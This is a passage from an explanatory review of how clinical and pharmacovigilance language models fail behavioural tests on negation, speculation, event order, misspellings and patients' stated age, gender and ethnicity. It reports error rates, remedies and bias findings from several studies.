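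The results for cheerful posts fit this explanation. ADE reports are usually complaints, so a model might use negative feeling as a stand-in for an ADE and miss reports from patients who are content overall. To test this, MacPhail and colleagues followed mentions of milder ADEs, such as cravings for sweets, with good news like "Still, I am happy my symptoms have reduced". The models detected 72% and 68% of these ADEs, at or slightly above their usual recall, so a happy tone doesn't seem to lower recall. But the test has no cases with the label "no ADE", so a model that labelled most sentences of this form "ADE" would also do well. The two tests suggest that how patients feel about an effect has little influence on the models' output. This would do no harm when a patient is untroubled by a mild ADE, but it would make welcome effects hard to distinguish from ADEs, because the two differ in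 little else.

### Before and after the drug

A symptom that began before the patient took a drug can't be an adverse drug event caused by that drug. Expressions of temporal order were the most common of the four phenomena, but they appeared in only eight of the 1,000 tweets.

The simplest cases use words like "before" and "after". "Before taking cymbalta, I experienced Insomnia" does not describe an adverse drug event (ADE), but "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft" does. Other cases give one time, as in "3 months ago I started being treated with zoloft, now I started encountering insomnia". The hardest cases give two times, as in "I was enduring Insomnia for 6 weeks, 8 weeks ago I started taking cymbalta." The reader has to compare 8 with 6 to work out that the drug came first.

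With no times given, BioRedditBERT recognised 48% of the ADEs and XLM-RoBERTa 25%. XLM-RoBERTa also wrongly labelled at least 26% of the sentences with the symptom first as "ADE" in each of the three wordings. It therefore used that label no more often when the symptom followed the drug than when it came before, so the order of events was not driving its answers on these sentences. BioRedditBERT did somewhat better, labelling 48% of sentences "ADE" with the drug first and between 22% and 46% with the symptom first, depending on the wording.

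Both models did well on ADEs when the sentence gave one time, with recall of 90% and 80%. When it gave two times, recall was back below the held-out level. The one-time result does not establish that the models can follow a timeline when given a date. Judging by the case counts, the one-time sentences followed only two patterns, and phrases like "now I started encountering" may simply resemble the way people report ADEs in the training tweets.

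Some of the expected labels are also debatable. The annotators of the training tweets marked an ADE only if the patient connected the symptom with the drug, whereas in the templates, any harmful effect that follows the drug counts as an ADE. "After taking zoloft, I had blackouts" implies a connection, but the acid reflux sentence hardly does, so a model that rejects it may be applying the annotators' rule correctly. This doesn't explain the errors on sentences where the symptom came before the drug, because those labels are clearly correct.

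### Why the two models differ

BioRedditBERT did better than XLM-RoBERTa on ADEs with no times given (48% against 25%) and on ADEs next to an unrelated negation (60% against 41%). The experiment can't show that medical training caused these differences, because the models also differ in their architecture, their vocabulary and the languages they learned, and MacPhail and colleagues report results for one fine-tuned copy of each. McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT varied widely, so a second copy of XLM-RoBERTa might have beaten BioRedditBERT on some of these tests.

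Since every template appears with each of the five drug names, MacPhail and colleagues could also check whether the name affects the results. It should not, because none of the four capabilities depends on which antidepressant the patient took. XLM-RoBERTa's results varied slightly from name to name. MacPhail and colleagues suggest this may be because the names differ in how often they occur in the training data: "cymbalta" appears 742 times in one form or another, "effexor" 312, "zoloft" 100, "Effexor XR" 23 and "effexorxr" never. Five names are too few to tell, and since one of them was new to the model, it is perhaps surprising that the results varied so little. All five are also brand names of antidepressants or variants of them, so the test doesn't measure how the model would handle, for example, a newly approved cancer drug with an unfamiliar name.

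### Denied reactions

Denials are the only kind of statement without an ADE that both models handled nearly as well as ordinary tweets. The models correctly rejected 92% and 94% of denials. This may be because the collection included 246 rewritten tweets, without which the models would have seen very few denials.

The models had more trouble when the negative word applied to something other than the reaction, as in "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered Insomnia". BioRedditBERT found 60% of these adverse drug events (ADEs), below its usual recall of 68%, and XLM-RoBERTa found only 41%. XLM-RoBERTa seems to have partly learned that a negative word means "no ADE", wherever it appears. The evidence is limited because the 300 cases come from four sentence patterns, but the same problem appears in experiments on real tweets.

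The 246 rewritten tweets come from one of those experiments. Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2021), in *NADE*, built a data set to test how ADE extraction models handle denials. An extraction model marks the words that name the reaction rather than labeling the whole tweet. It tags each word B for the beginning of an ADE, I for a word inside one, or O for everything else. If every tag is O, the model has found no ADE. A false positive is a marked phrase that isn't an ADE, and a single tweet can contain several.

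To find real denials, Scaboro and colleagues took 24,857 tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as free of ADEs and kept the 3,897 that contained a negative word or phrase. Four volunteers read these. In most, the negation had nothing to do with a reaction ("But I'm not on adderall and I am feasting"). All four volunteers accepted 73 tweets as denials, including one about a Humira injection that reads "No pain no inflammation no nothinggggh". The volunteers also negated 260 tweets that did report ADEs, changing as little as possible, so that "fluoxetine, got me going crazy" became "fluoxetine, didn't get me going crazy". They discarded seven of these, leaving 253.

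All the real denials went into the test set, and all the rewritten ones were reserved for training. This is a good design because a model that had only learned the volunteers' style of rewriting would gain nothing from it on the test. However, the search relied on a list of negative words, so it could not find denials phrased without one, and the rule that all four volunteers had to agree probably removed the more ambiguous tweets. Both limitations would tend to make the test easier than real life.

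The models did badly on denials when their training data contained none. BERT produced 73.4 false positives on the 73 denials (an average over five training runs), or about one per tweet, compared with 42.6 on 195 ordinary tweets without an ADE. PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, was only slightly better, with 67.4 false positives on the denials. SpanBERT, a BERT variant pretrained to predict whole missing phrases, had 100.8.

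### Suspected reactions

People also write about reactions that they only suspect or have read about. MacPhail and colleagues' templates cover neither speculation nor questions, although both were more common than negation in their sample of 1,000 tweets (1.1% contained speculation and 1.6% were questions).

*Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2022) extended the NADE data with tweets that speculate about side effects, creating SNAX. One is a news item saying that the US drug regulator, the FDA, is investigating a "possible link" between the diabetes drug saxagliptin and heart failure. As before, real tweets were used for the test and rewritten ones for training, with 73 and 227 speculations respectively. Speculation was harder to write than negation. Starting from the same 260 tweets, the volunteers failed to agree on 33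 speculative versions but only 9 negated ones. Some of the test labels also look debatable. The volunteers classed a tweet saying that Humira "seems like it has more see effects than reliefs" as speculation, though a drug-safety reviewer might well read it as a report of side effects.

The full test set has 540 tweets: 200 that report an ADE, 194 ordinary ones that don't, and the 73 denials and 73 speculations. SNAX adds a fourth model, EnDR-BERT. Because the groups differ in size, the table below converts the published counts into false positives per 100 tweets. The models in the table were trained without any denials or speculations.

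| Model | Denials | Speculations | Ordinary tweets without an ADE | Tweets reporting an ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 101 | 57 | 22 | 25 |
| SpanBERT | 124 | 78 | 37 | 26 |
| PubMedBERT | 90 | 61 | 25 | 20 |
| EnDR-BERT | 83 | 63 | 23 | 19 |

Per tweet, speculation produces between two and three times as many false positives as ordinary text without an ADE in all four models. Scaboro and colleagues conclude that the two affect the models about equally, because their false positive counts are similar (46.2 and 45.0 for EnDR-BERT), but there are only 73 speculations and 194 ordinary tweets. The models handle speculation better than denial.

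These rates don't directly show how much work reviewers would face, because SNAX contains far more denials and speculations than a normal stream of tweets. Applying EnDR-BERT's error rates to the mix of tweets in MacPhail and colleagues' data gives a rough correction. Among 1,000 tweets, about 88 would report an ADE, 1 would deny one, 11 would speculate about one and 900 would be ordinary. The model would produce around 233 false positives, only about 8 of them from denials and speculations. The rest would come mainly from ordinary tweets, because there are so many of them, even though the error rate on them is lower.

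The mix could change quickly, though. If a regulator announces an investigation into a drug, thousands of people may repeat the news or ask each other about it. A monitoring system that classifies speculation as fact would then report a surge in reactions that did not occur.

### More training examples or a filter

Scaboro and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one adds the rewritten tweets to the training data. The other keeps the extraction model unchanged but filters its output, detecting negation and speculation and deleting any ADE that falls within the scope of either.

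The study compared two filters for detecting negation. The first, NegEx, is a 2001 algorithm designed for hospital discharge summaries. It needs no training and uses a list of negative phrases and hand-written patterns to decide whether a nearby medical term is negated. The second is a BERT model trained to mark the scope of a negation (the words it applies to) using BioScope, a collection of biomedical documents with these scopes already marked. For speculation, the study used another neural filter and SpecEx, a NegEx-style filter built for the study from the speculative phrases in BioScope.

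If A(t) is the set of phrases that the extraction model marks in text t, and N(t) is the set of stretches that the filter considers negated, the combined system keeps

{a in A(t) : a does not overlap any n in N(t)}

In the tweet "Metoprolol is NOT known to cause hypokalemia", the extraction model marks "hypokalemia" as an adverse drug event (ADE), and the negation filter marks everything from "NOT" onwards. The two overlap, so the system correctly drops the ADE. But the filter also deletes some real ADEs that people describe in negative words, such as the inability to sleep in "After taking this drug I cannot sleep anymore". Because the filter can only remove phrases, it may lower recall but cannot raise it.

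The scores give half credit for finding part of an ADE. With Par as the number of partial matches:

- precision = (TP + 0.5 × Par) / (TP + Par + FP)
- recall = (TP + 0.5 × Par) / (TP + Par + FN)

In the 2021 experiments, adding all 253 rewritten denials reduced BERT's false positives from 161.2 to 101.6, about as much as NegEx did (106.4). But NegEx lowered recall more, by 7.6 to 8.2 percentage points depending on the model, compared with 1.7 to 4.5 for the added denials. As a control, Scaboro and colleagues added 100 ordinary tweets without ADEs instead. Performance didn't change, so the improvement came from the denials and not just from having more data.

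It is less clear how many examples a model needs. BERT barely improved with 50 or 100 rewritten tweets, which left 69.0 false positives on the denials, but the number fell to 42.4 with 150 and 23.2 with 253. SpanBERT's results were erratic even when averaged over five runs, with a total of 134.2 at 200 examples that rose again to 179.8 at 253.

The 2022 results for EnDR-BERT, the best of the four models, show the whole range of options:

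| Remedy | False positives, total | On denials | On speculations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 189.8 | 60.6 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 72.9 | 59.2 |
| Added training examples, both kinds | 99.0 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 61.7 | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| NegEx | 137.2 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 54.4 | 65.4 | 59.4 |
| SpecEx | 107.2 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Both neural filters | 82.2 | 22.6 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 57.2 |
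| Added examples and both neural filters | 53.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 59.0 |

The added training examples nearly halved the false positives but lowered recall by 4.5 points. Adding both neural filters removed another 45 false positives and lowered recall by 16 more points. If each of the 200 tweets reporting an ADE mentions exactly one, the training examples avoid about ten false positives for every additional ADE missed, while the filters avoid between one and two. The untreated model finds almost three quarters of the ADEs and about half of its predictions are wrong, while the model with every remedy applied finds about half of the ADEs and a third of its predictions are wrong. F1 doesn't show this difference, because the two models score 59.2 and 59.0.

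Filtering out speculation is especially harmful to recall, which SpecEx alone lowered by 17 points. SpecEx also removed almost half of the false positives on denials, which it wasn't built to detect, so it probably deletes far too much. One likely reason is that people hedge when they describe real reactions. Somebody who writes that a new tablet is "probably" why they feel sick is reporting an ADE, and people may not be any more definite than that in a tweet. BioScope consists of formal biomedical writing, where hedging has a different role, and only 280 of the 3,190 sentences used to train the neural filter contained any speculation.

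Scaboro and colleagues recommend adding training examples of both denials and speculations, and say this has only positive effects. The combination gave the highest F1 of the training options for EnDR-BERT, BERT and PubMedBERT, but for SpanBERT, adding speculations to denials raised false positives from 181.5 to 198.5 and lowered F1 from 58.5 to 55.8. Training on both kinds also lowered recall in every model compared with no remedy. The researchers recommend the filters mainly when nobody can produce new training data, and combining filters with added examples only for users who care much more about precision than recall. They argue that this is often the case on social media, where other patients will report a reaction the system misses once, but not when the text is a single patient's record.

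MacPhail and colleagues' negation results seem to show the same trade-off in the opposite direction. Their models, which were trained on rewritten denials, rejected over 90% of the denials in the templates but missed many ADEs that appeared near a negative word. The researchers did not train a copy without the rewritten tweets, so it is unclear how much of this the tweets caused.

### Newer models

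All six encoders in these studies date from about 2018 to 2020, and their failure rates can't be carried over to the best models of 2026. But similar models are still used in drug-safety research. *Overview of the 10th Social Media Mining for Health (# SMM4H)* (Klein, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 teams registered for the workshop's six tasks that year. *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health (#SMM4H)* (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues, 2026) counts 110 teams for eight tasks. The workshop now also covers sources such as clinical notes, but it still runs a competition on classifying posts as ADE or no ADE. At least two of the teams that beat the average in that competition used XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a bigger version of one of the models that MacPhail and colleagues tested.

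The 2025 competition covered English, French, German and Russian. Caron (2025), in *Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers*, reached a macro F1 of 0.633 there with this model. In 2026 the organisers added Mandarin, Japanese and Farsi, with no training data for Farsi. Das, Aich and Chowdhury (2026), in *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026*, scored 0.609, against a mean of 0.547 and a median of 0.580 across entries. These figures are not evidence of a decline from MacPhail and colleagues' 0.70, because that score is for English only and for the ADE label alone. They indicate that ADE classification across languages was far from solved for the typical entrant in 2026.

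Scores on narrower tasks are much higher. Caron also entered a competition to find adverse events and vaccine failures in Reddit posts about the shingles vaccine, and got an F1 of 0.951 with five encoders voting together. *Waldo*, a study of adverse events in people's own unstructured reports, compared several models on one data set. A statistical model based on short word sequences had an F1 of 0.22, BERT 0.70 and RoBERTa, a later encoder in the same family, 0.95. RoBERTa made 34 errors, 12 of them misses, which mostly involved mental symptoms such as anxiety and paranoia or irritation of the tongue and lungs. So a better encoder can eliminate most of the errors on a given data set. But these are again held-out scores, which could be high even if the models misread denials.

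As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for an LLM on MacPhail and colleagues' templates, on NADE or on SNAX. Current LLMs would very likely get most of the template sentences right, since the sentences are short and the reasoning is easy. Results would depend most on the set-up for beneficial effects, because whether welcome weight loss counts as an ADE is a matter of definition. An encoder has to infer that definition from its training labels, whereas a developer can write it into an LLM's prompt. The experiment would cost little to run, as the templates are public and all 11,265 cases total about 180,000 words.

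The closest available evidence comes from *irAE-GPT*, which tested how well GPT models find immune-related adverse events (side effects of cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system) in hospital notes. The models' false alarms far outnumbered their missed events, and the researchers reviewed 261 notes with false alarms by hand. In 186 of them (71.3%), the patient had the condition, but the note gave either no cause or a cause other than the cancer drug. In another 44 (16.9%), the event was hypothetical, uncertain or about someone other than the patient, much like the speculations in SNAX. These counts don't give a failure rate for such statements, because they exclude the ones the models read correctly. In 22 notes (8.4%), the model was right and the human annotators had missed a real event.

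## What do such tests find in models that read hospital notes?

Hospital notes are more regular in style than patients' tweets, but models misread some of the same things in both. Unlike most tweets, notes usually give the patient's age and sex, and it isn't always clear how much these should affect a prediction. Few hospitals make their notes public, so most of the research uses MIMIC, a collection of de-identified intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the results may not hold elsewhere.

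### Past and present habits

Discharge summaries often have a short "social history" section about how the patient lives. In *MIMIC-SBDH*, Ahsan, Ohnuki and colleagues (2021) labelled this section in 7,025 MIMIC summaries for social support, education, employment, housing, and the use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. For each substance, the label is present, past, never, unsure or not mentioned. They trained three models for each factor. Two, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees and use word frequencies but not word order. The third is the clinical encoder Bio-ClinicalBERT.

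The researchers then used CheckList to write test sentences in the style of the notes. They aimed for 200 cases for each combination of capability and factor, but judging from the published percentages, some tests had fewer. The table shows how often Bio-ClinicalBERT failed. Blank cells are combinations they did not test.

| Factor | Held-out macro F1 | Negation | Past habits | Relatives | Misspellings |
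|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has social support | 0.958 | 44.5% | | | 1.9% |
| Has lost social support | 0.907 | 13.3% | | | 2.5% |
| Education | 0.839 | | | 70.9% | 13.1% |
| Employment | 0.896 | 8.0% | | 9.0% | 12.2% |
| Housing | 0.797 | 1.3% | | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| Alcohol | 0.705 | 27.1% | 77.8% | 43.0% | 18.0% |
| Tobacco | 0.745 | 0.6% | 46.4% | 17.5% | 12.4% |
| Drugs | 0.581 | 4.3% | 98.7% | 6.0% | 3.3% |

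The "past habits" cases mention an earlier habit together with the current one. Some describe a patient who quit, and others a relapse, such as "Had stopped opiates. Started again 1 month ago." All three models had high failure rates on these cases, between 46% and 99%. A hospital that used such a model to find patients who need help with drinking could easily overlook someone who had started drinking again.

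Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few examples of past use. Tobacco has by far the most (2,121 summaries, against 515 for alcohol and 221 for drugs), and two of the three models failed least often on it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bio-ClinicalBERT had an F1 of 0.855 for past tobacco use on held-out notes and still failed almost half of the tobacco cases. It had probably learned common phrases like "former smoker" without learning to work out the current status when a sentence mentions both stopping and starting. Separate failure rates for quitting and relapse would help check this, but the study gives only one figure per substance.

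The annotation rules also made the task harder. Annotators labelled both "no alcohol abuse" and "history of alcohol abuse" as unsure, because a person who doesn't abuse alcohol may still drink. The rule is defensible, but a model has to infer it from a few hundred examples. Bio-ClinicalBERT's F1 for "unsure" was only 0.34 to 0.55.

### Statements about family

"Negation" has a broader meaning in this study than in the tests of adverse drug event models. For social support, it includes bereavement and divorce, so the correct answer for "Husband died recently" is no current support. Bio-ClinicalBERT got 44.5% of these cases wrong despite its held-out F1 of 0.958, the highest in the table.

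To find out why, Ahsan and colleagues looked at which words mattered most to the two tree-based models. For current support, these were mainly words for relationships, such as "daughter" and "husband". Because the models count words, "husband" is still counted when the note says he has died. For lost support, the important words included "widowed" and "died", and the models failed only 11% to 15% of cases. The researchers didn't do a similar analysis for Bio-ClinicalBERT, but its failures follow the same pattern.

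Another test added a sentence about a relative, for example that the son of a patient who doesn't drink is an alcoholic. The patient's label should stay the same. The random forest and XGBoost, which ignore word order, failed 87% and 88% of these cases for drugs, as expected. Bio-ClinicalBERT failed only 6% for drugs but 43% for alcohol and 71% for education. Only about 200 of the 7,025 summaries mention the patient's own education, so the model had little chance to learn that "Daughter is a medical student" is about somebody else.

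### Absent, possible or present

Assertion detection is a more general version of this task. For each condition in a note, a model decides whether the doctor reports that the patient has it, doesn't have it, might have it, and so on. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems on the test set of i2b2 2010, a standard collection of clinical notes labelled with six categories. The table gives the scores for NegEx (the list of negative phrases from 2001), a fine-tuned BioBERT encoder, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a prompted GPT-4o.

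| Status | Example | Cases | NegEx | BioBERT | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" | 8,622 | | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.937 |
| Absent | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.891 |
| Possible | "likely embolic" | 652 | | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.692 |
| Hypothetical | tablets to take if pain occurs | 445 | | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.677 |
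| Conditional | breathless when climbing stairs | 148 | | 0.590 | | |
| Someone else's | a mother's heart attack | 131 | | 0.913 | 0.943 | 0.805 |

Clear denials are close to solved for the fine-tuned models, while "possible" and "conditional" remain difficult. GPT-4o's weighted average of 0.901 hides its weakness on the rarer categories because over two thirds of the cases are "present". The comparison may be unfair to GPT-4o. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which offers competing models, and they replaced medical terms in the text that GPT-4o read to comply with the data licence. GPT-4o is also now two generations old.

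A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the same difficulty. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested it on 500 short passages, 100 for each of five levels of certainty. Its F1 score was 94.6 out of 100 for conditions that were certainly absent, 72.2 for probable ones and 67.0 for possible ones.

Some of that gap probably comes from the labels. A program assigned them by matching phrases, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of its output correct. Some distinctions in the phrase list are also very fine: "concerning for" pneumonia counts as probable, but "concern for" pneumonia means only that the doctor intends to check for it. Gemini improved to 82.7 on probable and 76.2 on possible conditions when it classified several passages together, which suggests that some of its difficulty came from where the researchers had set the boundaries between categories.

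Recognizing when a clinical fact is denied or uncertain has practical value. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), about 16% of the clinical facts in 43 patients' records were denied, uncertain or otherwise not present. A question-answering system that used assertion labels scored an average of 16.1 percentage points higher on questions where these distinctions mattered. Its negation labels had an F1 of 0.970, though on only 189 physician-checked mentions.

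Hospitals that summarise notes with an LLM before classifying them also risk losing the uncertainty in the original notes. Du and colleagues asked three LLMs to summarise notes for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Where the models kept a condition, they turned 38% to 45% of the uncertain statements about it into definite ones. Telling them to preserve uncertainty reduced this to between 24% and 40%. A classifier could therefore read every sentence of a summary correctly and still treat a suspected pneumonia as confirmed.

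### Changing the patient's age, gender and ethnicity

Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, tested models that use what doctors knew at admission to predict the diagnoses at discharge and whether the patient will die in hospital. They took 9,829 MIMIC notes from the held-out test set and made a full copy of the set for each patient group. In the "female" copy, a program changed the stated gender and the pronouns of every patient who wasn't already female. Other copies described every patient as male or as transgender. The age copies covered every year from 18 to 89, plus "over 90". For ethnicity, the copies described every patient as White, African American, Hispanic or Asian, and one copy gave no ethnicity.

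All three models are encoders that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data. BioBERT and PubMedBERT were pretrained on biomedical papers, and CORe is a version of BioBERT with extra pretraining on patient outcomes. Their areas under the curve ranged from 82.8% to 83.8% for predicting diagnoses and from 82.6% to 84.3% for predicting mortality, so the usual evaluation gives little reason to prefer one over another.

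To compare groups, van Aken and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over a whole copy and calculated a deviation:

c_i = p_i − (Σ p_j) / N

Here p_i is the average predicted probability for group i, and the sum runs over the N other groups. They used this formula for diagnoses, but it works equally well for the average mortality predictions below.

| Description in every note | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
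|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
| Male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| Transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| No ethnicity | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |
| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Asian | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.330 |
| Hispanic | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |

For CORe, the deviation for the transgender copy is 0.229 − (0.239 + 0.245)/2 = −0.013, or about 5% below the average for the other two groups. The deviation is −0.008 for PubMedBERT and −0.003 for BioBERT.

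The deviations for all groups always add up to zero, which makes them easy to misread. PubMedBERT's deviation for men is +0.0025, even though the model predicts a lower risk for men than for women, because the average for transgender patients is even lower. Averaging can also hide large effects. If an edit raised the predicted risk by ten points for half of the patients and lowered it by ten for the other half, the deviation would be zero. Adding a flip rate would be useful for detecting such effects.

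The table also shows that the models disagree about patients' overall risk, a problem unrelated to gender or ethnicity. PubMedBERT gives these patients an average risk of death of about 33%, and BioBERT gives them about 12%. At least one of these averages must be far from the patients' actual death rate. The area under the curve doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on how a model ranks patients.

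### Results for gender and age

All three models predicted a lower risk of death when the note described the patient as transgender. The training data contained only seven such patients, and Van Aken and colleagues think the models may have learned that most of them were young. The models could then underestimate the risk of death for an older transgender patient, even though the edited notes still give the patient's age.

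Seven patients are far too few to learn a death rate from. Even if all seven had survived, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in three. PubMedBERT also gave lower predictions for most of the 24 most common diagnoses in the transgender copy, with exceptions including drug abuse and irregular heart rhythm. The predictions of CORe and BioBERT changed less. Gender's clearest effect on BioBERT was a lower predicted probability of urinary tract disorders for men, which is medically plausible because of anatomical differences.

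The models differed most on age. BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed between ages 18 and 89 but shifted for patients over 90. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90. CORe's predictions followed the death rates in its training data most closely, including many of the irregular peaks and dips. The three models were more alike in their diagnosis predictions. For example, they predicted more kidney failure in older patients and more drug abuse in younger ones. But they gave 73-year-olds a higher risk of irregular heart rhythm than 74-year-olds. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the models treat each age as a separate word and don't represent 73 and 74 as consecutive numbers.

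### Results for ethnicity

Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the average predicted risk of death in all three models. The differences between ethnicities were small, at most 0.004, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to ethnicity and how much to the added word. Rewording the notes without changing their meaning would have provided a baseline. This matters because Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that paraphrasing medical questions changed an LLM's answers almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did.

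Notes that mention ethnicity at all may also be unusual. In a set of MIMIC discharge summaries used for *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), only 4.3% did. A model could learn to associate the mention itself with whatever distinguishes those patients or their doctors.

The diagnosis predictions are more concerning. PubMedBERT predicted higher probabilities of high blood pressure and drug abuse when the note described the patient as African American, and of unspecified anaemia when it described the patient as Hispanic. The words "African American" lowered the predicted probability of many diagnoses in CORe and, to a lesser extent, in BioBERT. If doctors used such a model to catch risks they might have overlooked, they would get fewer warnings about patients described as African American.

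Van Aken and colleagues emphasise that PubMedBERT, which had the best test scores, was also especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity, but its lead over CORe was only about 0.2 points on each task. They attribute the differences between models to pretraining. However, they tested one fine-tuned copy of each model, so part of the cause could be chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in random seed can respond differently to altered inputs.

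### When should a prediction change?

A patient of 85 is more likely to die in hospital than one of 25 with the same complaint, so a good model should take age into account, but BioBERT would score better on an invariance test if it ignored age. Sex matters only for some diagnoses. Ethnicity is more contentious because, although some conditions are more common in some groups, hospital records often assign ethnicity incorrectly, and using it in medical decisions can lead to worse care. Doctors' prejudices can also affect how they treat patients of a particular age or sex, so the data may be biased even when age or sex is a real risk factor.

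Checking predictions against what happened to the patients doesn't resolve this. Ignoring false diagnoses, the chance that a disease appears in a patient's record is

P(recorded) = P(disease) × P(doctor records it, given the disease)

Suppose that 20% of patients in two groups have a disease, and that doctors recognise it in 90% of cases in the first group but 60% in the second. The records will show rates of 18% and 12%. A model that predicts 12% for the second group will do well on held-out data but help preserve the gap in diagnosis. Hospitals record deaths more reliably than diagnoses, but whether a patient dies depends partly on their treatment. As van Aken and colleagues put it, the data show only one of many possible paths for each patient.

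These tests measure how predictions change without scoring the changes as right or wrong. This avoids treating biased records as the truth. It also lets testers study groups that are almost absent from the data, since they can write "transgender" into thousands of notes without needing thousands of transgender patients.

But whether a deviation is a fault depends on the characteristic being tested. A deviation near zero is a fault in BioBERT's mortality predictions by age but would probably be desirable in predictions by ethnicity. The method also doesn't show how large a justified change should be. Van Aken and colleagues compare the deviations with differences between groups in the training data, which are about ten times larger for gender. That comparison has limited use because real groups also differ in age and illness, while the edited copies differ only in the description.

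Van Aken and colleagues call the urinary tract finding plausible and the lower predictions for African American patients potentially harmful. Both judgements are reasonable, but they rest on medical knowledge from outside the test. The researchers recommend that medical professionals help decide which characteristics should affect a prediction.

Ahsan and Wallace argue that a model need not always give positive answers equally often for every race, because a model held to that standard might ignore clinically relevant differences. For their tests, they chose tasks in which they consider race irrelevant. In one, a model reads a summary of a hospital stay and decides whether the patient's own history contains evidence of a condition. The researchers added either "African-American" or "white" to each summary and measured the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no". In a 9-billion-parameter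 version of Google's Gemma 2, adding "African-American" raised the log-odds for uterine fibroids by 0.51 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. In a smaller version, it multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for both cocaine abuse and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

Fibroids are more common among Black women, so a model that estimated risk for a screening programme might be right to make the same adjustment. Ahsan and Wallace object to it here because the task was to look for evidence in one person's history. But the prompt asked whether the patient was at risk, and population rates are arguably relevant to that. Ahsan and Wallace would at least want the model to disclose that it had used race. In another experiment, they altered the models' internal activity to make them treat patients as Black, and the models then predicted more often that a patient would become belligerent. None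 of the models' explanations mentioned race, so a doctor could not have detected the effect by reading them.

### Tests with an expected direction

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, found a way to score some changes as correct. They edited the age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs in 1,001 MIMIC intensive-care notes, one characteristic at a time, and had eight LLMs predict death and length of stay. Clinical guidelines indicate which vital signs are dangerous, so for these the researchers could specify a direction. They graded each value from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to +2 (very high) and defined the change in severity as

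Δs = |grade of new value| − |grade of old value|

The predicted risk should rise if Δs is positive and fall if it is negative. For example, raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute moves the grade from 0 to +2, so the predicted risk of death should rise.

On the full notes, the models' mortality predictions moved in the expected direction 67% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced each note with a short list of the patient's demographics and vital signs, the figure rose to 88%. The share of edits that changed the predicted label also rose, from 4.4% to 21.9%. In a full note, a single number is one of many details that can affect the prediction, so results from short templates may poorly predict how strongly a model will react to the same fact in a real note.

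A model can respond in the right direction and still predict badly. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, responded in the right direction most often on the full notes (73%) but had the lowest accuracy (28%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy (88%) but got the direction right only 65% of the time. All the models were less accurate than predicting survival for every patient, which would have been right 93% of the time because only 7% died.

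Some of the expected directions are also debatable. A systolic blood pressure of 120 to 139 is classed as high on the scale, so a rise from 115 to 125 should increase the predicted risk of death, although few intensive-care doctors would find that change alarming. The researchers drew new values evenly from each range, and the "very low" range for heart rate runs from 1 to 40, so some of the patients have a pulse that nobody could survive for long.

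For age, gender and ethnicity, Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues again measure how predictions change, without a correct answer to compare them with. Edits to gender or ethnicity changed up to 23% of predicted labels. Where the differences were statistically significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White and Asian patients, which the researchers link to known inequalities in health care. However, the models could barely predict length of stay. With four equally common categories, they averaged 29% accuracy on the full notes, compared with 25% for guessing.

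Other researchers have chosen their edits more carefully. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests emergency triage by LLMs, leaves out pregnancy and conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints when it swaps a patient's gender. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) varies sex and race together, with twelve versions of each emergency record, because a bias may affect Black women, for example, without affecting Black men or White women. Conditions that only one sex can have are easy to exclude, but it is much harder to decide whether to exclude chest pain, which may call for different risk estimates in a man and a woman of the same age.

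## How much do misspellings, abbreviations and synonyms matter?

Unlike a change to a patient's age, a typing error can't justify a different prediction as long as a reader can still tell which word the writer meant. Researchers call such errors and other harmless variations noise, and can usually generate it automatically. Encoders from around 2020 lost several points when a single word changed. More recent LLMs mostly handle misspellings, but do worse when words are missing or when a drug appears under a less familiar name.

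### Sixteen operations on clinical text

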